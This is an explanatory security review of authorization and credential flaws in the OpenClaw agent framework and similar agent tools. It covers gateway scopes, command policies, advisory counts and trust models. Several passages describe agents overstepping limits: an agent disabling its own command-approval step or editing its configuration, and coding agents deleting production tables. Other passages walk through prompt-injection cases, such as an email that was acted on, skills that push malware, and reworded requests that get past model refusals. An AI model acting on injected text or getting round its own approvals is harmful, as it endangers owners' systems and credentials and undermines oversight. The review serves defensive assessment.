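# Authorization bypass and credential-handling flaws in open-source AI agent frameworks

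## What an AI agent framework is and how it handles a request

An AI agent framework is software that lets a language model act on a computer by running commands, reading and changing files, browsing the web, and sending messages. The model only produces text, and the framework turns some of that text into actions, usually with the permissions of the person who installed it. The framework therefore has to control whose requests the agent may carry out and which actions it may take. Most advisories (published notices of a security flaw) about such software concern flaws in these controls.

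OpenClaw, a free framework that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps, has the largest public record of such flaws. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. From the project's version history, the developer Simon Willison (2026) extracted every title its front page has had: Warelay on 24 November 2025, when it relayed WhatsApp messages, CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Lawyers for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had objected to the resemblance between "Clawd" and "Claude". *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) incorrectly gives the name at release as Clawdbot. A reviewer may find any of these names in old commits or configuration files.

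OpenClaw spread quickly. When it announced its present name, Steinberger counted over 100,000 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. In mid-February Willison (2026) put the figure at 196,000, with 10,000 commits from 600 contributors in under three months, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 stars by 26 August. The project also attracted security researchers. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. An audit by the security firm Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 more vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), and on 26 September OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) reported a high-severity flaw in the Slack component. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between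 GitHub and CVE tracking* attributes the burst of reports partly to the project's popularity. This is a reasonable inference, and a framework with few advisories may have had few people looking for flaws.

### From the chat app to the gateway

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw installation sends it a Telegram message asking it to find every file in the project folder that mentions a certain invoice. The message first reaches a channel adapter, the component that connects OpenClaw to one chat service. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist, identifies the conversation, and queues the message at the gateway, the framework's central server.

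An allowlist permits only what it lists, while a denylist permits everything except what it lists. The sender check is an allowlist. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* gives an example of a denylist, in which a `deny` entry blocks a user from one family of models without affecting the user's other permitted models.

By default, a stranger who messages an OpenClaw agent receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores them until the owner approves the code, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. The owner can instead set a list of allowed senders in advance, open the channel to everyone, or turn off direct messages. OpenClaw also checks who can run slash commands, which control the agent itself. It uses the channel's allowlist and pairing records for this unless the owner writes a separate list. NVD's *CVE-2026-22170 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database,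 describes how an empty allowlist made the sender restrictions ineffective in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.22 with the optional BlueBubbles plugin.

Requests can also reach the gateway without going through a chat adapter. The command line, the web interface and paired phones connect to it, mostly over WebSocket, and programs can use HTTP if the operator (the person or program entitled to run and configure the gateway) turns that on. Each HTTP request carries its own credentials and gets one reply. A WebSocket connection stays open, so a phone app identifies itself in an opening `connect` message and then sends many requests over the same connection. OpenClaw serves both on one port, and its *Gateway architecture* gives a default address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Callers who use either route bypass the Telegram adapter's sender check, so the gateway has to check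 them itself.

The gateway has to establish who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). To authenticate, each WebSocket client signs a challenge with its device's identity. A new device needs approval, which the gateway can grant automatically when the connection comes directly from its own machine. The gateway also requires its configured password, token or other proof of identity, unless the operator has switched that requirement off.

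The most common credential is a bearer token, a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. An HTTP request carries it in a header, as `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the string. Anyone who copies the token gets the same access as its owner. OpenClaw's *OpenAI chat completions*, the manual page for one of the HTTP routes, equates the gateway's shared token with full operator access. The gateway ignores any header in which the holder of that token requests narrower rights.

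The gateway authorizes requests using scopes, which are named permissions attached to a caller. A client with `operator.read` can list sessions and read logs. With `operator.write` it can also send messages and invoke tools, and `operator.admin` lets it change the configuration and includes every other operator scope. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, the gateway derives the required scope from the contents of each request and refuses any method to which the developers have not assigned a scope.

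One early flaw shows why authentication alone does not suffice. Only administrators were allowed to change the list of people who may write to the agent, and the direct route for changing configuration enforced that rule. But a client with only write scope could send a chat message containing the command that edits the list. The gateway had authenticated the client, but the code behind the command did not check the client's scope again. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* records the flaw and its repair in version 2026.3.24. A trust boundary is any line between parties with different rights, where the software must check whether the caller is authorized to do what it requests.

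### From the model to the host computer

The gateway passes the accepted message to the agent runtime, the loop that turns a request into model calls and actions. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the runtime finds the conversation and the workspace (the project folder the agent works in), then builds a prompt from standing instructions, context files and "skills" (instruction files that add abilities). It also picks the model and the credentials for it.

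Those credentials often come from environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. `OPENCLAW_GATEWAY_TOKEN`, for instance, can hold the gateway's token. A .env file stores such settings as lines of plain text so that the owner doesn't have to type them each time. OpenClaw first uses the settings its process already has, then checks a .env file in the current folder, and then one in its own state folder. A later source never overrides an earlier one. Because a workspace may contain files from strangers, OpenClaw also checks where a setting came from. OpenClaw's *Environment variables* classes a workspace's .env file as a lower-trust source, and the program ignores provider credentials and protected runtime controls that it finds there.

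The prompt then goes to the model provider, which may be an outside company or a server on the owner's own network. The provider can check the account that pays for the call, but it can't reliably check whether the model should obey each sentence in the prompt. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Australia's ADM+S research centre reported that the researcher Matvey Kukuy sent an email containing a malicious prompt to an OpenClaw instance, which acted on the prompt immediately. Steinberger has called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry. The checks that come after the model must therefore allow for the possibility that a stranger's text prompted the action.

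A model outputs either a reply or a tool call. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes a tool call as structured output that requests a specific tool and gives its parameters. For the invoice, the model might output a call to run `rg`, a text-search program, on the project folder. The runtime checks the parameters against the tool's schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts and their types. A plugin can also block the call at this point. The schema check catches malformed calls, but a well-formed call to delete the folder would pass.

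Whether a shell command may run is a matter for the command policy. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes:

- `deny` blocks every command on the host;
- `allowlist` runs only commands on the exec allowlist, the list of commands an agent may run without asking for approval;
- `ask` runs listed commands and asks about the others;
- `auto` runs listed commands and sends eligible others to a review step, which can allow the command once, refuse it or refer it to a human;
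- `full` runs commands without the ordinary prompts.

Entries on the list are glob patterns, in which a wildcard such as `*` stands for any run of characters, so one entry can cover a whole folder of programs. A bare `rg` on the list matches the search program when the system finds it through its usual search path, but not a file of the same name in the workspace. The list applies only if the operator has chosen a mode that uses it. On gateway and node hosts the default is `full` with prompts off, so the invoice search would run without being checked against an allowlist. Checking the effective policy (`openclaw exec-policy show` prints it for the local machine) before studying the patterns saves time.

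The last component is the host computer, which runs the commands. Suwansathit and colleagues distinguish sandboxed commands from all others. A sandboxed command runs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that can access only the files and network connections its configuration allows. Any other command runs directly in the host's shell, where only the operating system account's limits apply. The output goes back to the model, which may call another tool or write the answer that the adapter delivers to Telegram.

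### How to read an advisory

A flaw in any of these checks may have both a GHSA number and a CVE number. GHSA numbers come from GitHub's advisory system, where a project's maintainers can publish a notice beside their code, and CVE numbers come from an international register. The two systems often list the same flaw, but a reviewer who searches only one will miss entries. VPNCentral reported that the surge of OpenClaw notices widened the gap between them.

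*CVE-2026-62186* (2026) is a typical record from OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source software. It lists the matching GHSA number, a summary, the weakness classes, a severity score and the first repaired version, 2026.6.8. The flaw involved the model override, a request field or header that makes the agent use a different model from the configured one. A lower-trust caller, meaning anyone who can reach the agent but has fewer rights than the operator who owns it, could use the override to do things that should have required stronger authorization. The summary is vague about what those things were, so finding out requires reading the patch. The record also lists the test release 2026.6.8-beta.2 as affected, so a version whose number begins with "2026.6.8" is not necessarily repaired.

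The weakness classes come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which sorts flaws by the kind of mistake that causes them. Four of these classes recur in agent frameworks.

CWE-862 (missing authorization) means that software performs an action without checking whether the caller is allowed to request it. CWE-863 (incorrect authorization) means that the software performs a check but gets the wrong result. The model-override record carries both labels. Which label fits often depends on how one describes the code, because a route that lacks a check present in similar routes can look like either.

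CWE-22, path traversal, occurs when software is supposed to restrict file access to one folder but accepts a file name that leads outside it through steps up to a parent folder. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28453* (2026) describes a case in OpenClaw that an attacker could exploit over the network without an account. CWE-184, an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, is the typical failure of a denylist. For example, a filter may block a dangerous option's full name but miss an abbreviation that the program also accepts. Suwansathit and colleagues found that abbreviated options were one way to bypass OpenClaw's command checks.

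The severity score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst rates a flaw on a fixed set of questions. The ratings are written as a string of abbreviations, and a formula converts them into the score. Under CVSS version 4.0, the model override is rated as a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network (AV:N), with little difficulty (AC:L), without special conditions (AT:N), with a low level of privilege (PR:L) and without help from a user (UI:N). The potential loss of confidentiality is high (VC:H). The effects on integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability (whether the service keeps running) are low (VI:L, VA:L). The last three ratings indicate no harm to other systems. The resulting score is 7.2, or "High".

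The severity score is less exact than it looks. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* concerns an allowlist entry that named only a program, such as `echo`, and so also allowed a different local file with the same name. The flaw scores 7.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 5.1 under CVSS 4.0. Both the formula and the ratings entered into it differ. The CVSS 3.1 ratings are for a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while the CVSS 4.0 ratings are for a low loss of integrity only. Both sets rate the attack as easy, although the flaw arises only on macOS, with an optional feature switched on and an allowlist entry that names only a program. CVSS base scores measure how bad a flaw is where it applies, not how many installations it applies to or how likely an attack is. For a given system, the preconditions described in the advisory matter at least as much as the score.

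The review starts by looking at where reported flaws cluster and writing down who is trusted. It then tests the entry points, which are network routes, chat senders and the choice of model. The next checks cover command patterns, the project's .env file and stored credentials. Ranking the flaws and proving that the repairs work come last because both depend on the earlier findings.

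## How agents widen the attack surface and where reported flaws cluster

A program's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can influence it. In an ordinary application, the code determines what the program does, so an attacker who can't change the code has to find a mistake in how it handles input. Agent frameworks contain such mistakes too, but their behaviour also depends on a model, and anyone whose text the model reads has some influence over what it does next.

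### What an agent exposes

An agent framework runs any model output it recognises as a tool call. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) wrote out a complete tool call with arguments of their choosing and asked the model to repeat it. All six frameworks they tested, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, ran the repeated text as a genuine call. In the LangGraph test, which used a small Llama model and harmless dummy tools, the model refused the first request and no tool ran. When the researchers reworded the request, the model produced the call and refused again only after the tool had run. Tools therefore need to validate their arguments as untrusted input.

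Data that the model reads can become instructions, and much of it arrives by routes that developers thought carried only information. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four OpenClaw advisories in which outside text reached the prompt through Slack channel details, log headers, the names of linked resources and parts of file paths. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that prompt injection against a chat system may produce misleading text, while the same attack on an agent with tools can run code or send out private data. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a specially written email could trigger without the user clicking anything.

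Skills carry this risk especially directly because OpenClaw loads their text as trusted instructions. One skill on ClawHub, the project's public skill registry, was advertised as providing financial data. Its instruction file listed another program, which was malware, as a prerequisite for the user to install. The agent only had to relay this requirement. Because the user ran the installer, OpenClaw's command policy had no command to check.

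A single process also handles many inbound channels. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's gateway accepts messages from iMessage, WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord and passes them all to a model that can operate the host. OpenClaw had 15 channel adapters, each with its own code for checking senders, and an attacker needs only one weak check. Agents can also send messages to one another. OpenClaw used to store a message from another agent session as though the user had typed it, so an attacker who controlled one session could give instructions to others. The fix labels these messages with their origin.

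The credentials for all these services are stored together. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, investigated a case from 25 January 2026 in which a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. According to MITRE (2026), the researcher could read credentials for various connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also gained root access, the highest level of control, inside the container by prompting the agent through its chat interface.

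Finally, attackers can combine weak checks in separate layers. Suwansathit and colleagues show how the flaws in three OpenClaw advisories, none of them critical, together let an attacker with a stolen gateway token run commands on the host. Tools can also leak credentials in combination even when neither looks flawed alone. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two tools that share memory. One fetches news and keeps its access key in that memory. The other sends the memory's contents to a server that stores the user's preferences, so the key reaches a server that does not need it.

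### Where the 470 OpenClaw advisories fall

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted the 470 OpenClaw advisories into ten surfaces, meaning the interfaces where the vulnerable operations occur, and marked the attack stages at which each surface is useful. For selected cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix. The advisories arrived in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit up to 16 February, 150 in the last twelve days of February, and 247 from March to mid-April. The table compares an early snapshot with the full set.

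| Surface | February 2026 | April 2026 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, including file and browser tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text in the model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
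| Model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

In February the command policy had the most advisories. By April it had fallen to third, even though its count rose by 31. The gateway and the chat channels received 165 of the 280 advisories added since February, and together they had just over half of all advisories by April.

The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high, together 45% of its total. The container boundary has far fewer advisories, but 16 of its 39 (41%) are critical or high. For example, OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking them, so a setting could give the container access to Docker's control socket. A program with that access can start new containers and reach the host's files. The developers had no existing check to correct, and the fix added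 691 lines.

A reviewer with limited time should start with the gateway and the channel adapters, because they account for half the advisories and an attacker who gets past them reaches everything behind them. The command policy and the tools come next, bringing the total to 82% of the advisories. If the agent runs its commands in a container, the reviewer should also check the container settings early, since there are few of them and mistakes there tend to be severe.

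These counts come from one project, and a framework without chat channels will have no channel flaws. The ranking changed within two months, which suggests that it depends partly on where researchers were looking. The counts also depend on how researchers file flaws. They filed three advisories for three ways around the command policy, although all three exploited the same mistaken premise about how to read a command. Suwansathit and colleagues report no second coder or measure of agreement, so it is hard to know how many advisories another team would have classified differently.

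Another problem is that the paper's detailed sections still use February subtotals. The channel section covers 35 advisories, but the full table lists 119, and the gateway section covers 40, but the table lists 121. The tool section gives 57, which is the sum of February's 40 tool advisories and 17 container advisories.

In Suwansathit and colleagues' breakdown, the use of sender names that people can change explains 13 of the 35 February advisories, although the paper attributes the channel flaws to this single recurring cause. Another 10 involve failures to verify that a message came from the chat service, and 12 involve leaks or injected content. The paper gives no breakdown for the 84 later advisories. The full table is the better guide to where flaws cluster, and the detailed sections are mainly useful for explaining individual flaws.

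A study of user reports also supports starting with access checks. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. The researchers assigned 521 weakness labels, of which 184 (35.3%) concerned access control, 96 the exposure of sensitive data and 87 injection. Two annotators working independently agreed exactly on 96.6% of items. The labels describe what people reported, and the researchers did not confirm that each report was an exploitable flaw. For example, one user complained that the agent had started sending Discord and Instagram messages without permission, which could have been a flaw or a misunderstood setting.

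### Skills, other agents and tool servers

Studies of other systems find many of the same weaknesses, although they define and count them differently.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. After removing duplicates, very short skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, they scanned the remaining 31,132 with code analysis and language-model classifiers. The scanner flagged 26.1% for at least one weakness, most commonly data exfiltration (13.3%) and privilege escalation (11.8%). The odds of a weakness were 2.12 times as high for skills that included scripts as for skills with only instructions.

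The study defines a weakness broadly, to include deliberate malware, careless code, such as a dependency without a fixed version, and patterns that could enable harm, such as overly broad file access. The 5.2% of skills with a high-severity pattern are a better indication of serious danger, though such a pattern doesn't prove that a skill's creator meant harm. On skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, the scanner found 82.5% of the real cases, and 86.7% of its warnings were correct. If those rates held for the whole collection, false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and about 27% of skills would have a weakness.

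Santra and colleagues studied complete agents using their tool ACaM, which works out what an agent can do from its source code, without relying on the descriptions of its tools. In 43 Python agents from public GitHub repositories, it found 123 critical paths, 107 leading to code execution and 16 to exposed credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that each of these paths exists in the code. ACaM also found 1,692 paths for indirect prompt injection, where hostile text enters through something a tool reads, but only an AI verifier checked those. A path in the code does not prove that an attack would succeed, so the team built working exploits for ten findings across nine agents. Seven needed only public input, such as a prompt or a web page, and three required write access to files the agent uses.

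Prompt injection makes up 88% of the paths in this study, while text in the model's context accounts for 2.3% of the OpenClaw advisories. The difference probably comes from what each study counts. An advisory usually records something that maintainers can patch, whereas nearly any agent that reads web pages has an injection path that no single patch will close. The low share of advisories therefore doesn't show that the risk is low.

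Tool servers have been easier to test in bulk. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets separate programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to agents. Ananto and colleagues built a fuzzer, a program that sends software many hostile inputs, and used each tool's description to decide which inputs the tool should refuse. They narrowed 13,875 records to 273 servers that ran and returned at least one successful result. Manual review reduced 508 candidate bugs to 253, in 118 servers.

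The bugs affected 43% of the servers tested, but most were modest. In 115 cases a tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and in 58 an input could forge lines in a log. Another 64 were path traversal, and only 3 let an attacker run operating system commands. Some failures were serious enough to affect the test machine. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened. The sample leaves out many servers that need an account or an outside service to work, and those could be better or worse.

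### How many agents the internet can reach

OpenClaw's gateway listens only locally by default, so an instance is on the public internet only if someone has made it reachable. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 such instances on 31 January 2026. Censys also published its search query, which makes its count the easiest to assess. The query looked for control pages whose titles contained either of two earlier project names, so it would have missed pages that already used the name OpenClaw. A matching title shows that a page is reachable but doesn't show whether a stranger could get past the login.

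Other firms reported higher figures. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* says the security firm Bitsight counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* cites 40,214 from the firm SecurityScorecard, across 28,663 internet addresses. A post on longform.social gives two later figures, 135,000 from SecurityScorecard in February and 63,070 from Censys on 31 March.

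These numbers support the conclusion that tens of thousands of instances were reachable in early 2026. They cannot be used to measure growth, because the firms used different methods and some counted over a period while others counted on one day. A reviewer can determine whether a particular installation is reachable by checking which network addresses the gateway listens on and whether a proxy forwards traffic to it.

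MCP servers have a similar problem. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found about 640 active servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414, of which 380 had some deficiency in authentication. Those 380 were not necessarily all open to anyone, since a server may lack OAuth, a standard way of granting access, and still require another credential.

Such counts go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 were missing from the next scan three days later. Scans also miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks, a limit that *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) acknowledges for its own search.

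### Whether these are just ordinary flaws

Many of the reported flaws, such as missing permission checks, path traversal and exposed control pages, are old problems in web software. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that the immediate risk comes from access and exposed infrastructure rather than from autonomous behaviour. The MCP results support this, as nearly all the bugs belong to classes that predate language models. Two of Santra and colleagues' ten exploits don't involve the model. The agent loads a data file that an attacker has altered, and the attacker's code runs during startup, before the model has made any decision.

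Agents can expose ordinary flaws to more attackers. One MCP server that Ananto and colleagues tested has a tool for taking screenshots of web pages that would also open files on the server's own disk and return them as images. In a conventional application, only someone who could call that function directly could exploit the mistake. When an agent uses the tool, the model supplies the address, so a stranger might exploit the flaw by writing a web page that the model reads. Most of these flaws still need conventional repairs, such as adding a missing permission check, which a better model won't supply.

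Prompt injection also cannot be fixed the way older injection flaws were. Database software can use parameterized queries to keep data separate from commands, but Santra and colleagues point out that a prompt has no such boundary. Safety training is only a partial substitute. All ten of the researchers' exploits worked on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunt versions, but all ten succeeded once the researchers worded the prompts more subtly. They did not test larger models, which may resist better.

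A reviewer can therefore use ordinary methods for most of the work, but should treat any value the model supplies as input from the least trusted person whose text the model may have read.

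## Writing down who is trusted before testing

A review should begin with a written list of who can influence the system and what each of them may do, because without one a tester can't tell whether some behaviour is a flaw. Suppose two people share an OpenClaw gateway and one reads the other's conversations with the agent. This would be a serious flaw in a hosted service with separate customer accounts, but OpenClaw's maintainers consider it normal because both people are trusted operators under their rules.

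### OpenClaw's stated trust model

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway has one trust boundary, which contains either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who might attack one another need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating system accounts or on separate machines. An earlier version of the documentation assumed one trusted operator, so reviewers should read the policy for the release they are reviewing.

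OpenClaw treats everyone who authenticates to the gateway, and anyone who can edit its configuration folder, as a trusted operator. Scopes limit what each client can do, but OpenClaw describes them as a guardrail within one trusted group and doesn't claim that they keep hostile users apart. The gateway uses session identifiers only to match messages to conversations, so someone who uses another person's identifier hasn't bypassed a check.

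OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code too. They run inside the gateway's process with the same operating system privileges, so they can read its files and run commands. A vulnerability report must therefore show more than an installed plugin doing something harmful. OpenClaw would count it as a real flaw if, for example, a plugin could be loaded without authentication.

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* puts public internet exposure out of scope, along with prompt injection on its own. If a report shows only that a stranger's text can make the agent use a tool it was already allowed to use, the maintainers will usually close it. They will consider a report if the text gets the agent past authentication, a tool policy, an approval step or the sandbox.

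In OpenClaw group chats, the allowlist controls who can trigger the agent, but quoted messages from people who aren't on the list still reach the model by default. OpenClaw classes reports of this as suggestions for hardening, and an operator can filter the quotes with the `contextVisibility` setting.

### The model and its operator's configuration

Because of prompt injection, the security policy does not treat the language model as a trusted party, even though the model acts for the operator, often with the operator's permissions. The model therefore may not take some actions that the owner can, even when it is working for the owner. For example, it may not change the gateway's configuration. OpenClaw's developers needed four repairs in spring 2026 to enforce this restriction.

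The agent's `gateway` tool can save configuration changes through its `config.patch` and `config.apply` operations. Only the owner's agent sessions can use it. That restriction doesn't help if the owner asks the agent to summarise a web page that contains hostile instructions. Saved changes survive a restart, so one successful injection could weaken the installation until somebody noticed.

In versions up to 2026.3.24, the agent could use this tool to turn off the approval step for its own shell commands. OSV's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026) shows that the maintainers considered whether this behaviour was acceptable under their trust model, decided it was not, and released a fix in 2026.3.28.

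Version 2026.4.14 extended the restriction by blocking the tool from switching on any setting that OpenClaw's security audit lists as dangerous, such as the one that disables device identity checks. According to OpenClaw's release notes, nothing changed for authenticated operators who send the same edit directly to the gateway, so the edit was a flaw only when the model made it.

The guard still missed many settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) lists the sandbox policy, plugin activation, the gateway's authentication and encryption, MCP servers and file-access protections, among others. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) credits the researcher zsx with the report and Keen Security Lab with coordinating it. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), version 2026.4.20 extended the guard to these settings, as well as to overrides for individual agents and edits to single entries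 in a list.

That repair kept the original design, a denylist that developers maintained by hand. Each time the project gained a sensitive setting, someone had to remember to add it to the list. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) reports that the list no longer covered every sensitive setting, which left those for command execution, network proxies and credential forwarding open to the model.

Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. Miggo's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* traces the change to the function that checks the agent's edits. The agent can now edit only some prompt and model settings and the rules for when it responds to a mention. Any new setting stays protected unless a developer adds it to the list.

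The first three repairs blocked particular settings. Only the fourth changed how the guard handles unlisted settings, which is the behaviour to check in any similar guard. The weakness labels are less help in finding such cases. OSV's advisory record classifies the last flaw as missing authorization, while OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) classifies it as an incomplete denylist, which fits the description better.

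The allowlist also covers only the `gateway` tool. Under the default command policy, the agent could presumably edit the configuration file with a shell command instead, so the guard protects most when the operator has also restricted shell and file access. For agents that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends denying both `gateway` and `cron`, which creates scheduled jobs that keep running after the original task ends.

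### The dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

Steinberger defends the maintainers' approach in a post on the OpenClaw website. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 reports, of which the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports rated critical. Some of the rejected reports were about the agent running commands, or about harm that a person who already holds the token can do. Steinberger writes that the maintainers used to stop work to investigate each report, but could not keep doing so at fifteen reports a day. They needed a quick way to sort the reports, and now ask reporters to show which documented boundary the attack crosses.

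The figures show why the project needed such a test, but they aren't evidence that the test is right, because the maintainers used their own trust model to decide which reports were invalid.

One objection is that software offering a read-only scope should enforce it, because an operator may reasonably give that scope to someone who shouldn't be able to write. The maintainers have often decided in line with this view, even though their documentation calls scopes a guardrail. GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) calls the missing scope check in the chat command for editing the sender list "a real authorization flaw", even without assuming that hostile users share a gateway. Another GitLab record notes that similar commands for configuration and plugins already required administrator scope, so the code showed where the boundary was meant to be.

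OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) describes a related failure in which some plugin routes gave write permission to requests that declared only read permission. The maintainers accepted this as a flaw too, but rated its severity low under their own trust model.

Critics also object that people do not run OpenClaw as the model assumes. In April, users of the forum Hacker News discussed a flaw that let a client with limited access approve a device as an administrator, in the thread *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*. Steinberger confirmed the flaw there but called the practical risk very low, especially for a single user. Critics replied that anyone could get the limited access on a public gateway without authentication. They cited a claim that 63% of exposed instances had no authentication, but other participants could not find a source for that figure. The objection holds for any public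 gateway without authentication, whatever the true percentage.

*OpenClaw MEDIA* (Gong, 2026) describes a harder case for the maintainers. An ordinary member of a group chat could make the agent attach local files to its reply, including one that held the owner's key for a model provider. Gong had denied the agent every tool, and OpenClaw blocked its shell commands, but the code that attached files didn't check the tool rules. By Gong's account, Steinberger committed a fix the day after the report, and the project then closed the report as out of scope.

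The attacker had no access to the gateway, so the rule about hostile operators sharing one doesn't apply. OpenClaw's maintainers also hold that everyone who can message an agent shares its tool authority, but the owner had removed that authority. If Gong's account is accurate, the report met the maintainers' own test.

Steinberger has a stronger reply to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers had switched off the guardrails, used no sandbox and given the agents broad shell access, so the results don't describe a default installation. The results may still apply to installations set up the same way.

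The project has since extended its trust model to include teams, and version 2026.5.12-beta.1 of OpenClaw added tool rules that depend on who sent the message. Operators can also assign named roles that limit which agents a person may use and whose sessions they may see. These roles are off unless the operator configures them, and OpenClaw still recommends a separate gateway for each tenant.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the assumptions suit closed systems and fail once strangers can reach the software. They trace the advisories to trust decisions that each part of the code makes separately, without a shared rule. They propose that each request carry a record of who started it, so that one policy can check that person's rights wherever the request goes. This would help with the missing scope checks, though the gateway couldn't use the record to determine whether two colleagues trust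 each other.

A reviewer can avoid much of the dispute by reporting software flaws and unsafe deployments separately. If a documented control fails, the reviewer should tell the maintainers. If users who distrust each other share a gateway, the installation is unsafe even when every control works as documented, and its owner has to separate those users.

### Authority beyond the task

An agent can also do damage without any attacker or broken check, because it has more access than its work requires. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) compare an agent's mandate with its effective authority. The mandate is what its instructions and the organisation's policies authorise for a task, and the effective authority is everything it can cause with its tools and credentials. They propose that security teams record a lasting gap between the two as a vulnerability, even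 if every component behaves as documented.

In their example, three developers on a team had switched off command approvals for their coding agents because the prompts slowed them down. The agents' environments also held credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The team lost no data because both were temporary tables that the developers had created and meant to rebuild. But nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran.

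An alert for that one command would miss the next harmful action, which might be changing a permission or copying a key. Salomon and colleagues instead recommend read-only production access by default, temporary extra rights when a task needs them, and separate authorization before an agent changes a production database's structure. They work for Bluebear Security, and the records behind their example are confidential, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

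*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that granted permissions may remain valid across sessions and be used for later operations that the user didn't anticipate. By default, OpenClaw runs host commands without prompts. Its maintainers don't classify this as a vulnerability, but a reviewer should still record it if the agent's job is only to answer questions about invoices.

### A worked trust table

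The example is an OpenClaw installation with one owner, a colleague whose client has `operator.write`, and an approved chat sender. The workspace contains code from a stranger, and the gateway has one plugin. The agent runs outside a sandbox under the default command policy. The table lists what each party may do directly under OpenClaw's rules.

| Party | May read | May change | May run |
|---|---|---|---|
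| Owner | Everything in the installation | Everything, including the configuration | Anything the owner's account can run |
| Scoped operator (`operator.write`) | Status, logs and sessions | Conversations and voice settings, but not the configuration | Agent tools, and commands on paired devices |
| Approved chat sender | What the agent can read and will repeat | What the agent's tools can change | What the agent's tool rules permit |
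| Author of a workspace file | Nothing | Only the file itself | Nothing |
| Plugin | Everything the gateway process can read | Everything the gateway process can change | Anything the gateway's account can run |
| Model | Its prompt, tool results and, by default, other agents' sessions | Files its tools can reach, and a few configuration settings | Any host command |

Some parties can do more than their rows in the table show, because they can act through the model. Someone who writes a workspace file has almost no rights directly, but gains everything in the model's row if the model reads the file and follows instructions in it. The approved chat sender can get most of the same access by asking the model. Restricting the model's tools on this installation would therefore limit the model, the file's writer and the chat sender.

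Some entries depend on settings that a reviewer has to look up. A colleague who connects over HTTP with the gateway's shared token has full operator rights, even if the owner intended a narrower scope. Unknown senders normally have to go through a pairing step, but OpenClaw's *Security* notes that a few workplace channels accept every member of the workspace by default.

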